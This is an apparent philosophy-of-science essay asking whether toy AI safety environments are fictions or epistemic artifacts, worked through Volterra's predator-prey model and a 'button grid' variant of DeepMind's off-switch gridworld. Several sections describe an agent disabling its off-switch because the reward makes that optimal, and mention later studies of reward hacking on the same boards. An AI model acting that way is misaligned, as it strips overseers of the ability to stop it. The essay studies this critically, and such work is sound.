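# Toy AI environments as fictions and as epistemic artifacts

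## Models, targets and toy AI environments

A toy AI environment is a small artificial world in which researchers study how an AI system might act. It can be a board of a few dozen squares, a choice between two or three options with numbers attached, or a paragraph about a machine that nobody has built. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from doing serious harm, use such worlds to study, for example, whether an agent (anything that chooses actions) would let people switch it off. No deployed system looks like one of these worlds, which raises the question of how researchers could learn about real AI from them.

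Philosophers of science have asked whether models in general are fictions or epistemic artifacts. Roman Frigg and Peter Godfrey-Smith hold that a model is an imagined system, something like a place in a novel. Tarja Knuuttila holds that it is an object people build to answer a question. Both positions are easier to understand when compared with an older, simpler view, in which a model stands for a piece of the world.

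### A model and its target

That piece of the world is the model's target system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* includes among its examples the billiard-ball model of a gas, whose target is a gas, and the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. The predator-prey model is a good one to examine in detail because its mathematics is short and its history is well documented.

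In 1925 the marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona asked his father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, why a pause in fishing would help sharks more than the fish they ate. According to *Modelling as Indirect Representation* (Knuuttila and Loettgers 2016), D'Ancona had compiled statistics on the Adriatic fisheries from 1905 to 1923 and found an unusual rise in predators towards the end of the First World War, when the fighting kept boats from fishing. *Lotka-Volterra Models* (Mahaffy 2010) reproduces the figures for the port of Fiume, where predators made up 12 percent of the catch in 1914, 36 percent in 1918 and 11 percent in 1923.

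Volterra answered with two species that live nowhere. Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, let the number of animals vary continuously, so that a population can contain a fraction of a fish. He let births and deaths go on at every moment and ignored differences of age and size. With N₁ for the number of prey and N₂ for the number of predators, he wrote:

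dN₁/dt = (ε₁ − γ₁N₂) N₁

dN₂/dt = (−ε₂ + γ₂N₁) N₂

Without each other, the prey multiply at the rate ε₁ and the predators starve at the rate ε₂. When they interact, γ₁ measures how much the predators hold back the prey, and γ₂ measures how much the prey feed the predators. The two populations then rise and fall in a cycle. Plentiful prey feed a growing population of predators, which reduce the number of prey until the predators starve and the prey recover.

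The answer to D'Ancona comes from the averages over a cycle. Dividing the first equation by N₁ makes its left side the rate of change of the logarithm of N₁. Since N₁ returns to its starting value after a full cycle, these changes add up to zero, and the average of ε₁ − γ₁N₂ must also be zero. The average number of predators is therefore ε₁/γ₁. The same steps applied to the second equation give an average of ε₂/γ₂ for the prey. If boats remove a constant fraction f of both species per unit of time, the growth rate of the prey falls to ε₁ − f and the death rate of the predators rises to ε₂ + f. The averages become (ε₁ − f)/γ₁ for the predators and (ε₂ + f)/γ₂ for the prey. As long as f stays below ε₁, fishing therefore lowers the average number of predators and raises the average number of prey. With ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = 0.5 and f = 0.25, for example, it cuts the predators by a quarter and raises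 the prey by half. When fishing stops, the shift reverses, which is what D'Ancona had seen in the markets.

Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, calls this a how-possibly explanation, because the regularity holds in a very simple model and so a mechanism of that sort could have produced it. Many mathematical biologists doubt that the model is realistic, and adding small terms to its equations changes its behavior qualitatively. Mahaffy also points out that the Fiume figures contain no cycles. They rise and fall once, with the war. The model got the direction of the change right but left a good deal else unmatched.

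Philosophers call the simplifications in such a model idealizations, and they usually distinguish two kinds. In Aristotelian idealization the modeler leaves out whatever seems irrelevant, as Volterra did with the seasons. In Galilean idealization the modeler deliberately includes something false, such as a fraction of a living fish. The distinction is blurred by a disagreement, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, over whether omissions make a description false. Some philosophers think a description that leaves something out can still be true. Others accept that leaving out a factor that makes a causal difference amounts to saying something false. On either view, a modeler can sometimes put the missing detail back. Volterra spent the rest of his life doing so, with later versions that allowed for crowding within a species and for the delay between feeding and breeding.

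A toy model idealizes heavily in both ways and keeps only a few causal factors. The encyclopedia gives the predator-prey model as a typical case and adds that toy models usually predict badly.

### When the target does not exist

On the usual view, people learn from a model because it represents its target. They reason about the model and then apply their conclusions to the target, which philosophers call surrogative reasoning. In *Models and Fictions in Science*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) distinguishes the model description, the system it specifies, and the target. The description can be made of words, equations or code, and the modeler compares the system it specifies with the target, looking for similarities. In Volterra's case, the description is the two equations and the target is the fish of the Adriatic. The system is the imagined pair of species that the equations describe, which would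 be physical if it were real.

Toy AI environments fit the first two corners well enough, but the third, the target, is harder to supply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes researchers building simplified AI systems to study safety problems that could emerge in more advanced ones. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments from the AI company DeepMind, likewise chose their problems with very powerful future agents in mind. The target is therefore often a system more capable than any that exists. Volterra could compare his result with the market records of Fiume, but there are no records of how an unbuilt machine behaved at its off-switch, and nobody can measure on it the quantities that a model would need. A more basic worry is that if representation is a relation between a model and a thing,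 it is hard to say what the model is related to when the thing does not exist.

Models of things that don't exist are an old problem for theories of representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), any such theory must make sense of models of the ether, of phlogiston (the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off) and of populations with four sexes. On some theories, these models don't represent anything. A future AI system differs from the ether because physicists wrongly believed that the ether existed, whereas nobody thinks the future system exists yet. The system may also come to exist later, in a form that depends partly on what people learn beforehand.

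*Representing Nonactual Targets* (2022) distinguishes models that have no target from models whose target is not actual. People study the first kind for their own sake, as they do with certain patterns of cells on a grid. One way to understand the second kind is to treat the target as a possibility. This suits AI safety fairly well, because a claim about a future system becomes a claim about what could happen. But there are many possible AI systems, and someone has to specify which of them a given model is about. When an engineer models an unbuilt bridge, the plans determine which bridge is meant. A toy AI environment is not a plan for anything, and a researcher who writes one with a disabling button in it is not proposing that anyone build the agent that presses it.

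Another response is to require less of the link between model and target. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, whose view Knuuttila and Loettgers examine, thinks that modelers first build and study a model and consider its relation to the world afterwards, if at all. The target may be one system or many, and it may be general, hypothetical or missing. Physicists sometimes talk in the same way. The review *Emergence* (2025) treats toy models as answers to questions about what is possible and does not require them to correspond to any real system. However, the history of Weisberg's main example, Volterra, partly counts against his view. Knuuttila and Loettgers find that Volterra set out to isolate the real causes at work in the Adriatic fisheries and turned to a hypothetical system because the real one was too complex for his mathematics. Even if Weisberg is right that a model needs no target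 while someone is building it, anyone who goes on to make a claim about future AI has introduced a target and needs some reason to think the claim is true of it.

### Decision problems and gridworlds

Most of these environments are based on the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities and a reward for each action in each state. At every step the agent observes the present state, chooses an action, collects the reward and moves to a new state, drawn at random using the probabilities in the table. The next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there, a restriction named after the Russian mathematician Markov.

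A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which in the simplest case assigns one action to each state. Its value in a state is the total reward that an agent following it can expect from there to the end. An optimal policy, in the definition that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives, has the highest value in every state at once. It may seem too much to hope that one rule is best everywhere, but in a standard MDP there always is one, and it need not involve any randomness. Anyone who knows the whole table can find it by working backwards from the last step. If V*(s′) is the best total obtainable from the next state s′ with the steps that remain, then the best total from the present state s is

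V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

where R is the reward for action a, T is the probability of reaching s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The optimal policy picks whichever action attains the maximum.

A reinforcement learning agent searches by trial and error for the best policy in an environment it does not know. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the agent has to estimate from experience the values that a mathematician could compute from a full description of the environment. The policy it ends up with, called the trained policy, can differ from the optimal policy because the learning algorithm may explore too little, estimate badly or stop early. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) describes two algorithms that DeepMind researchers trained on the same off-switch problem. One learned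 to press a button that disabled the off-switch, which earned the most reward, and the other walked straight to the goal. The second algorithm behaved as its designers wished, but it failed to find the policy that earned the most reward.

A gridworld is a small MDP laid out on a board. The agent occupies one square and can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. Some squares have an effect when the agent enters them, such as giving a reward or ending the episode (one run from start to finish). Leike and colleagues used boards of at most ten squares by ten. They say they chose this size because it makes the learning problem very simple and leaves fewer other factors that could explain a result.

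### Words, mathematics and running programs

The same story about an off-switch can take three quite different forms, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A toy environment can be described entirely in words. For example, a warehouse robot earns credit for each delivery, and a supervisor sometimes halts it in a narrow aisle. The robot discovers that a button on the wall disables the halt, and since a halted robot delivers nothing, it presses the button. This agent exists only in the description. Readers use their own judgment to work out what the robot would do, and they may fill gaps in the story differently, such as whether the robot also cares what the supervisor wants. Godfrey-Smith calls informal sketches of this kind word models and notes that no sharp line separates them from thought experiments.

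A mathematician can fill the gaps in the story by writing it as a decision problem, with a reward for the delivery, a reward for each step and a probability for the halt. The answer can then be proved or calculated, and two people who disagree about it can find the mistake. This doesn't require a computer and involves no learning. The result is the optimal policy, which is what an agent would do if it chose perfectly by the stated rewards.

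A programmer can go further by coding the warehouse as a gridworld and training a learning algorithm in it. The warehouse is still make-believe, but the algorithm, unlike a simulated shark, is the real thing, with whatever quirks it has. Researchers can observe its trained policy as they would the outcome of an experiment, and the policy can surprise people who have already solved the decision problem on paper. Researchers now put language models into these environments as well. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) both reuse boards from DeepMind's 2017 suite, including the off-switch board.

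### The button grid

The button grid, a version of the off-switch problem simple enough to solve by hand, makes these distinctions concrete. An agent starts in one corner of a board, earns 50 points if it reaches a goal, and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses a square where a stop mechanism has a 0.5 probability of permanently halting the agent. A button off to the side disables the mechanism. Going by way of the button takes 14 steps in total but lets the agent cross the square safely.

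The state of this MDP has to record both the agent's square and whether the agent has pressed the button. If it recorded only the square, whether a position carried a risk would depend on what the agent had done earlier, which would violate the Markov restriction. To simplify the arithmetic, the full walking penalty for a route applies even if the mechanism halts the agent on the way.

| Route | Steps | Chance of reaching the goal | Expected payment | Walking cost | Expected total |
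| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 8 | 0.5 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| By way of the button | 14 | 1 | 50 | 14 | 36 |

The optimal policy presses the button by a wide margin, and it would do so even if a halted agent lost points only for the steps it had taken. Under that rule, the direct route would do best with the stop square at the first step, where the agent would lose 1 point half the time and 8 points the other half, or 4.5 on average. The direct route would then be worth 20.5, still far below the 36 for pressing the button.

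If the detour to the button adds d steps, that route is worth 50 − (8 + d), or 42 − d, points. This exceeds the direct route's 17 points whenever d is below 25, and the routes tie at exactly 25. In general, with a goal worth G and a stop probability p, the direct route of n steps is worth (1 − p)G − n and the detour is worth G − n − d. The n cancels, so the button route is better whenever d < pG. In other words, the agent will take the detour if the extra steps lose it fewer points than it expects to lose by leaving the mechanism on. If the mechanism worked only one time in ten, the limit would be 5 extra steps, and the optimal policy would take the direct route, which would be worth 37 points against the detour's 36.

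DeepMind's off-switch environment has the same structure with somewhat different numbers. Its two routes take 8 and 12 steps, and a halted agent keeps losing a point per step until the episode ends, which makes pressing the button even more attractive. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that would neither seek nor avoid interruption, but their environment's rewards do not encourage this.

In the button grid, pressing the button follows from a reward for arriving and a device that sometimes prevents arrival. No one wrote in a wish to survive or a dislike of supervisors. Similarly, in Volterra's result, sharks gain from a pause in fishing though no one assumed that they would. Both models also idealize in the same two ways, by omission and by distortion. The grid omits the supervisor and the reason for the halt. It distorts by deciding the halt with a coin toss, whereas a real operator would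 presumably stop a machine because of something it was doing. An operator who saw the agent heading for the button might well stop it, which cannot happen in the grid.

Volterra, though, could compare his model with real fish. The calculations in the table are correct, and no future machine could make them wrong. But they describe an agent on a board, and the people who do them are mostly interested in something else. What, then, does someone learn by working through the button grid, and what do they learn it about?

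## The fiction account: how a description fixes what is true of an imagined system

On the fiction account, someone who works through the button grid learns about an imaginary board and agent that nobody has built. Two people can still disagree about what the agent would do, and one of them can be wrong. The account therefore has to explain how there can be facts about an invented system, and which facts those are.

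### Imagined systems

Biologists ask their readers to imagine a population of self-replicating molecules, and economists write about markets too simple to exist. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, takes such descriptions literally. He thinks these scientists are trying to understand a population or a market that is imaginary but would be concrete if it were real. They often use mathematics to study it, but it is still imaginary, just as Tolkien's Middle-earth would be if a geographer studied it mathematically.

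Not all science works this way. In his 2009 paper, Godfrey-Smith calls the method a "deliberate detour through fiction" and says Darwin's *Origin of Species* does not use it. Darwin wrote mainly about real organisms, in great detail. By contrast, Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of mathematical genetics, reasoned in the 1930s about populations of practically infinite size, with no spatial layout and only the simplest genetic differences between their members. Godfrey-Smith thinks that our understanding of evolution draws on both styles and that neither could have replaced the other.

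The detour is hard to avoid when writing equations. In ordinary prose, a writer can leave friction out by not mentioning it, but an equation of motion with no friction term describes an object that meets no friction. Similarly, the button grid's table of transition probabilities gives a supervisor stepping in a probability of zero, rather than just leaving that event unmentioned.

Some fiction is sparse, like a board with a few dozen squares. Godfrey-Smith likens elaborate computer simulations to richly realistic novels, and abstract models to parables, which he describes as "narrative algebra". People can imagine a scene schematically, with some features definite and others left open. The parable of the prodigal son doesn't name the father, just as the description of the button grid doesn't give the agent a weight or color.

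Scientists who work with imagined systems treat them as common property, so one scientist may discover that a model has a feature that another denied it had. Godfrey-Smith calls this attitude the "folk ontology" of modelers, meaning the view of what exists that is implicit in how they work. Philosophers don't have to share it. Many mathematicians work as though numbers were objects waiting to be discovered, and a philosopher can accept every theorem while denying that such objects exist. In *Models, Fictions, and Conditionals*, Godfrey-Smith (2019) tries to spell out the modelers' view. On this view, imaginary things differ from numbers because somebody has to think them up and because they are at least candidates for taking up space, though he admits that this category is "a bit of a mess".

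Some imagined systems could not exist even in principle. Godfrey-Smith takes an example from biology, where modelers often assume an infinite population whose members mate at random. Random mating means that every other member has the same probability q of becoming a given animal's mate. These probabilities must add up to 1, but infinitely many of them add up to zero if q is zero and to infinity if q is larger, so no value of q works. In a population of 1,001, q can be 0.001, because each animal has 1,000 possible mates. But in a finite population, chance alone shifts gene frequencies from one generation to the next, and the equations that biologists want to use hold only approximately.

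Godfrey-Smith suggests several solutions. The modelers may have a possible population in mind and describe it with mathematics that doesn't quite fit. They may be switching, without noticing, between fragments that are each consistent. Mathematicians could also allow infinitely small probabilities. The question matters because impossible things work well in literature, which makes it hard to believe that fictional things are real objects of some shadowy kind. If impossible models are just as useful to scientists, it is equally hard to believe that models are such objects. The button grid doesn't raise the problem because it has finitely many squares and a single coin toss.

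### Why a mathematical structure is not enough

An influential alternative identifies a model with a mathematical structure, which is a set of objects and the relations among them. The objects can be anything, and a relation is just a list of which objects stand in it. *Models and Fiction* (Frigg, 2010) argues that modelers need more than a structure. It considers three objects, a, b and c, with a relation that holds between a and b, b and c, and a and c. Three iron rods of different lengths have this structure, with "shorter than" as the relation, and so do three books at different prices. But nothing in the world has only this structure. For some part of the world to have it, something more concrete must also be true, such as that this part consists of three rods of different lengths.

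The concrete descriptions that scientists use for this purpose are almost never true of their targets. The structure that physicists use for the solar system belongs to perfect spheres of uniform density, which the planets are not. The description fits a hypothetical solar system, so Frigg concludes that an account of modeling has to make room for hypothetical systems. Frigg argues that they are needed even if we say the physicists are giving an idealized description of the real planets, because on the most plausible analysis, an idealized description of a thing is one that literally fits an idealized version of it.

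Frigg's examples come from physics, biology and economics, but his argument also applies to the button grid. Imagine a courier who earns 50 dollars for delivering a parcel and loses 1 dollar per minute. The direct road takes 8 minutes and passes a guard who confiscates the parcel half the time. The courier can instead take a 14-minute route through an office that issues a permit the guard will accept. If the streets are laid out like the board, the states, actions, probabilities and payments match those of the button grid one for one. The two have the same mathematical structure, and the courier should get the permit for the same reason that the optimal policy presses the button. But only the button grid is about a machine that disables its off-switch. Readers know this from the description, and it is why anyone in AI safety would care about the numbers.

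If models are imagined systems, a good deal needs explaining. Frigg lists six questions that any account should answer:

- When do two descriptions specify the same model?
- How can a model have physical properties if it doesn't exist in space and time?
- How can anyone compare a model with a real thing, or with another model?
- What makes a claim about a model true or false, especially when the description is silent on the matter?
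- How do people find out what is true in a model?
- What does someone who talks about models in this way have to believe exists?

### Props and principles

Frigg draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton, whose 1990 book *Mimesis as Make-Believe* explains novels and paintings through children's games. Suppose some children in a wood agree that every tree stump is a bear. The stumps become props, Walton's term for objects that prompt people to imagine something. The agreement is a principle of generation, a rule that fixes what to imagine given the prop. If a child puts a rope around a stump, then in the game she has lassoed a bear. A stump behind a bush is also a bear, even if no child has seen it, because what is true in the game depends on the props and the rules, not on what anyone imagines.

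A novel is also a prop, but its rules are public and more stable than those the children improvised. Frigg's example is Morris Zapp, a professor of English in David Lodge's *Changing Places*. Lodge writes that Zapp has started a series of commentaries meant to say everything there is to say about Jane Austen's novels. Readers learn directly from the text that Zapp is working on this series, so Frigg calls this a primary truth. Lodge doesn't state that Zapp is overconfident or that he will never finish, but readers infer both from what they know about academic projects and the people who take them on. These are implied truths. Readers can also assume that Zapp has a liver, but they have no grounds for assuming that he is a ballet dancer. Frigg calls the rules behind primary truths principles of direct generation, and the rules behind implied truths principles of indirect generation.

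Scientific models work in much the same way on his account. In the Newtonian model of the solar system, the spherical shape of the planets is a primary truth because it is part of the description. The shape of their orbits is not in the description. Their elliptical motion is an implied truth, which follows from the description through the laws of mechanics, the model's principles of indirect generation. Scientists working with a model spend most of their effort finding its implied truths. They can make discoveries about something they invented because they choose the description and the laws but not what follows from them.

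Frigg's condition for truth in a model follows directly from this framework. A claim p is true in a model if and only if the model description, together with the principles of generation, prescribes imagining p.

Truth in a model is therefore different from truth. The claim that 1968 was the year of student revolts is true both in the novel *Changing Places* and outside it. Zapp is a literary theorist only in the novel, because he does not exist outside it. White light does contain light of other colors, but Frigg says that this is false in Goethe's *Faust*.

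Several of the six questions now have answers. A model planet has mass in the sense that anyone who uses the model is to imagine it with mass, so the account doesn't need an object outside space and time that has mass. Walton doesn't believe that fictional objects exist, and Frigg sees no need to believe that model planets do. People can share an imagined model because the description and the principles are public, and those who follow them will imagine the same things. People find out about a model by working out what follows from its primary truths, often on paper or with a computer. Knuuttila thinks the fiction account gives these tools too small a part. For Godfrey-Smith, the computer is an aid to the imagination, which people need because they can specify systems whose behavior they can't work out unaided. If someone later solves the same problem by hand, they are still studying the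 same imagined system.

Frigg's account also eases the worry about models whose targets don't exist, because it separates two senses of "represent". A description represents a system in the first sense by prompting people to imagine it. The imagined system may or may not represent a target in the second sense. A picture of Bacchus prompts people to imagine the god but can't have him as its target, because he doesn't exist. Similarly, a toy AI environment can have definite content before anyone settles what, if anything, it models.

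### What is true in the button grid

The description of the button grid supplies its primary truths, such as that the agent starts in a corner and that the goal is worth 50 points. Some truths could be either primary or implied, depending on how someone presents the model. For example, it is a primary truth that the direct route takes 8 steps if a written description states this, but an implied one if readers get only a map of the board and have to count the squares.

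It is an implied truth that the agent presses the button, but this doesn't follow from arithmetic alone. The expected totals are 36 points with the button and 17 without, so the optimal policy is to press it. To conclude that the agent does press it, the reader also needs the principle that the agent acts optimally. People who solve decision problems are so used to this principle that they may not think to write it down.

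The claim that the agent fears death doesn't follow from the description or from these principles. The description mentions points and probabilities, and the principle of acting optimally determines the agent's actions from these without reference to feelings. It does follow that a halted agent misses points it could have earned, but a courier whose parcel is confiscated loses money in the same way. If the mechanism works only one time in ten, an agent following the same principle goes straight across the dangerous square, accepting a 10 percent chance of a permanent halt to come out 1 point ahead on average. An agent that dreaded being halted might well take the detour anyway.

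The claim that the agent has no fear isn't true in the model either. As Frigg notes, fictional worlds are incomplete, so many questions about them have no answer. Currie (2016), in *Models As Fictions, Fictions As Models*, gives the example of Lady Macbeth's children: it isn't true in the play that she had any specific number of them. It is therefore wrong to say either that the agent is afraid in the button grid or that it is fearless there. Stories that describe agents in everyday language leave many more such questions open.

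A reader who concludes that the agent fears death has probably added a principle of generation without noticing, such as that whatever avoids destruction is afraid of it. That rule would be sensible for reading a novel about a fox, but nobody has a complete list of the right rules for models. Theorists of fiction have proposed a reality principle, on which readers fill the gaps in a story with facts about the real world wherever the story allows, and a mutual belief principle, on which they fill them with what people in the author's society believed. Frigg says both give wrong results in science. He expects different disciplines to have different rules and leaves finding them to further work.

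The button grid shows how the reality principle goes wrong. Real machines drain their batteries, and the longer route would drain them further. Real supervisors might also step in if they saw a machine heading for the button. If the reality principle added facts like these to the grid, the totals of 36 and 17 would no longer hold.

The rule also can't simply be that whatever follows logically from the description is true in the model. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every claim. If an infinite population that mates at random contradicts the axioms of probability, then every claim about the animals would be true in that model, including absurd ones. Biologists don't draw such conclusions, so they must be following a narrower rule. Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that they reason within consistent fragments may be a first step towards stating it.

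### One board, two models

Frigg holds that two models are the same when exactly the same claims are true in both. One description can therefore yield two models. If physicists start from one description of a system and apply first classical mechanics and then quantum mechanics, they use different principles of indirect generation, so different claims are true in the two models.

The same thing happens when people read the button grid with different rules. One reader uses the rule "act optimally", and in the resulting model the agent presses the button. Another uses the rule "do what this learner does", for a particular learning algorithm. Whether the agent presses the button then depends on the algorithm, as it did when DeepMind researchers trained two algorithms on their own off-switch board. A learner that spends its early episodes bumping into walls gives a different model from the optimal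 one, even if it ends up pressing the button. The second rule is also incomplete as stated, because two training runs that draw different random numbers can end in different policies. Two researchers who disagree about what "the agent" does on this board may both be right, because they may be describing different models.

Under this strict condition, raising the goal's value from 50 points to 51 officially produces a new model, because a few claims change. But in practice, as Godfrey-Smith observes, modelers often specify a large class of systems related by algebra. For example, the rule for when the detour is worthwhile, d < pG, covers every button grid of this kind.

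People also make different kinds of claim about the agent, sometimes in the same words. Someone absorbed in the problem may say, "The agent presses the button." Frigg calls this an intrafictional claim. The speaker is taking part in the make-believe and doesn't believe that any agent is pressing anything. In a later discussion of the model, the same sentence is metafictional. It is short for "in the button grid, the agent presses the button", which is true in the ordinary sense. A transfictional claim compares the agent with something outside the model, such as the agent in another environment or a real system.

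Frigg reads transfictional claims as comparisons between properties in some relevant respect, which avoids comparing a real thing with one that doesn't exist. Godfrey-Smith doubts that this helps much, because many of the properties belong to nothing real, and he finds those about as puzzling as nonexistent objects. Whichever analysis is right, the distinction between kinds of claim matters for reading research on toy environments. "The agent disables its off-switch" can be a move within a model, a report about a model or a claim about an actual machine, and only the last is a reason for alarm.

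### Giere's objection, and why a fiction need not be false

Ronald Giere, whose work on models in the 1980s influenced Godfrey-Smith, thinks it is inappropriate to regard models as works of fiction. Giere (2008), in *Why Scientific Models are not Works of Fiction*, grants that the two are the same sort of thing, since both are creations of the human imagination, but objects that people use them differently. He is not persuaded otherwise because scientists sometimes speak of fictions themselves, or because many models are physically impossible to realize. He also fears that comparing models to fiction supports attacks on science.

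Godfrey-Smith replies that Giere has conceded the point in dispute, because he agrees with the people he is criticizing about what kind of thing a model is. Nobody had suggested that scientists use models as people use novels. Giere's fear about attacks on science, which Godfrey-Smith connects with creationism and postmodernism, is understandable but has no bearing on whether modelers work with imaginary systems.

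The fear does have some basis in the case of toy AI environments, because a company that disliked a result could dismiss it as just a story. But this would confuse fiction with falsehood, which is easy to do. In *Fiction in Science* (2010), Frigg acknowledges that science and fiction seem at first to have opposite aims, but he follows Walton in defining a fictional text by its function, which is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe. A newspaper report with its facts wrong is still a report, because readers are meant to believe it. Readers are meant to imagine what a novel describes, and they can imagine true things as well as false ones, so a novel that happened to get everything right would still be a novel.

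Calling the button grid a fiction leaves open whether anything real behaves like its agent. According to Frigg, particle physicists often propose a scenario simply as worth considering, work out its details and only later ask whether nature behaves that way. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, by contrast, used an imaginary fluid to study lines of force and, as Godfrey-Smith recounts, made clear that he was not proposing it even as a hypothesis. An engineer could build the button grid with a tiled floor, a small robot and a circuit that tosses the coin. The description would then be true of something real, and people could still use it as a prop.

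### Currie's objections

Gregory Currie's criticisms carry particular weight because he helped develop theories of truth in fiction. He now thinks the label "truth in fiction" misled people. Works of history also contain untrue claims and leave questions open, such as exactly how many times the assassins stabbed Caesar. The same is true of almanacs and data banks. He thinks philosophers of science need the general notion of truth according to a body of representations, and he sees no reason to expect models to resemble novels more than histories in this respect. He also dislikes the phrase "true in" because it suggests a place where the claims are true. A reader of *Oliver Twist* imagines that the actual world contains Oliver, without needing a second world between the book and reality.

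Most of Frigg's account survives this change of wording. If we say that the agent presses the button according to the description and the rules of the button grid, the same claims are true as before. What Frigg calls the world of a fiction is only a set of claims anyway. Currie does weaken the reason for looking to novels, since the rules that matter in the button grid are those of arithmetic and optimal choice, which do not come from literature. But one difference between models and histories still favors the comparison with fiction. A historian who wrote that forty men stabbed Caesar, when the real number was different, would have made a mistake, but a modeler who replaces a supervisor's judgment with a coin toss has not, because the description is meant to be imagined rather than believed.

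Currie also doubts that the philosophy of fiction can explain what modelers are talking about. Some philosophers hold that Sherlock Holmes is an abstract object created by Conan Doyle, in which case Holmes is neither human nor a detective. By the same reasoning, the frictionless surface in a physics problem is neither frictionless nor a surface, so the fiction account has no advantage over one that treats models as structures. Other philosophers say Holmes does not exist and readers only pretend he does. But pretending that Holmes is a detective differs from pretending that Poirot is one, and Currie thinks it is hard to explain the difference without referring to Holmes and Poirot.

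This problem is less serious for models than for novels. Readers of detective stories care which detective they are reading about, but the result in the button grid does not depend on which agent is on the board. We can state it without referring to a particular agent by saying that if there were a board like this and an agent that acted optimally on it, the agent would press the button. Godfrey-Smith now favors conditionals of this kind, which give imaginary objects no role, and adds an account of how they bear on real systems.

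The philosopher Arnon Levy avoids imaginary objects in another way. He holds that modelers always imagine things about a real target, so Volterra was imagining the Adriatic itself with two kinds of fish in it. Adam Toon has a similar view but, as Currie notes, treats cases in which scientists describe an imaginary system separately. Godfrey-Smith objects to Levy that some modeling doesn't seem to be about any actual system. Toy environments for machines that nobody has built are a clear example. Currie's view accounts for them better, because a reader can imagine that the actual world contains such a machine.

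Currie's remaining doubts concern learning. Once modelers have written down their equations, he says, those equations determine how the things in the model behave, whatever the modelers would have preferred. Novelists keep control over what each character does, often choosing for dramatic effect, and they can skip the parts where the causes are hard to follow. Novels also depend on their wording to convince, while the value of a model does not depend on any particular wording. Currie cites psychological research in which people had more confidence in a saying when it rhymed, and he suspects that vivid characters and emotional scenes have a similar effect.

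These differences are evidence against the idea that novels teach in the way models do. They do little to weaken Frigg's account, which needs only props and principles. They also suggest a simple check for readers of toy AI environments. If someone replaces "halt" with "kill" throughout the description of the button grid, the expected totals stay at 36 and 17. If readers then feel surer that the agent is afraid, the new word is the cause, because the model has not changed.

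## The artifact account: how a built object answers a question

Replacing "halt" with "kill" doesn't change the button grid's totals, but other changes of wording or notation matter a great deal. For example, turning a story about a warehouse robot into a table of steps and points lets anyone do the arithmetic by hand, which the story alone doesn't allow.

On the fiction account, the table is a prop, and the model is the system it prompts people to imagine. Knuuttila (2011), in *Modelling and representing*, treats the table as part of the model. She describes models as epistemic tools, concrete objects that people deliberately limit and learn from by building and manipulating them. Knuuttila (2021), in *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling*, bases this view on two claims, that modelers constrain a model so they can use it to answer a question, and that the representational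 tools they build it with are part of the model.

### Constraints that serve a question

Knuuttila calls models erotetic devices, meaning devices for answering questions. The question may come from theory or from a puzzling observation. To answer it, the modeler builds an artificial system in which some quantities depend on others, and keeps it small enough to study.

Volterra's predator-prey model is an example. Knuuttila (2020), in *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, traces some of its assumptions to Volterra's question and others to his tools. Ecologists of the time often attributed swings in animal numbers to changes in the environment. Volterra asked whether the dependence of two species on each other could produce such swings by itself, so he left the environment out. He had also long wanted to bring the methods of physics into biology, and differential equations need quantities that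 change smoothly, so his populations can contain a fraction of a fish. He treated all members of a species as alike to keep the equations manageable.

The assumptions of the button grid can be sorted in the same way. The grid has a button because the question is whether an agent would disable its off-switch. A coin toss stands in for the supervisor's judgment mostly because that judgment is hard to express as a number in a table of transition probabilities.

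Philosophers often regard idealizations as defects that later work should repair, or as a way to isolate the causes that matter. Knuuttila thinks the second view assumes too much, because modelers often build a model to find out which causes matter. Modelers also use assumptions both to shut out disturbances and to shape the situation to suit the mathematics, so a result may depend on the model as a whole, and it can be hard to tell which assumption is responsible.

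She is equally doubtful that people learn from models because models represent their targets. On strict theories, a model represents a target only if the two share a structure, which rules out many useful but inaccurate models. On looser theories, a model represents whatever competent people use it to represent. These fit scientific practice better, but they leave little content in the claim that representation explains learning. She doesn't deny that many models represent real systems, but she thinks that this is an achievement that needs its own evidence, and that an explanation of learning should begin with how people build and use the model.

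### Modes and media

The second part of the account concerns the tools. Knuuttila distinguishes a model's representational mode, the kind of symbolic device that carries its content, from its medium, the material that embodies it. Modes include equations, diagrams and ordinary language, while media include ink on paper, computers and living cells. English, for example, is a mode that people can use in the medium of speech or writing.

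The physical medium matters more in some models than in others. Volterra's equations are the same in chalk as in ink, though he could hardly have manipulated them without writing them down. The medium matters more in the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a hydraulic model of an economy in which colored water runs through tanks and channels. People draw conclusions about the economy's stocks and flows from how the water collects and drains. The machine is still partly symbolic, because someone has to interpret the water as part of an economy.

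Knuuttila uses physical models to argue that equations are more than a description. The San Francisco Bay model is a 1.5-acre reconstruction in which water imitates the bay's tides and rivers. Most people would say that the model is this physical object and that the technical drawings merely describe it. Volterra built his model out of equations, as others built theirs out of solid materials and water, and the counterpart of the drawings is the commentary in which he explained his assumptions. Philosophers who class his equations with the drawings are therefore treating similar cases differently. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the water in the Bay model really flows, whereas equations do not breed or starve. This is why Frigg looked for something else that could be said to do so.

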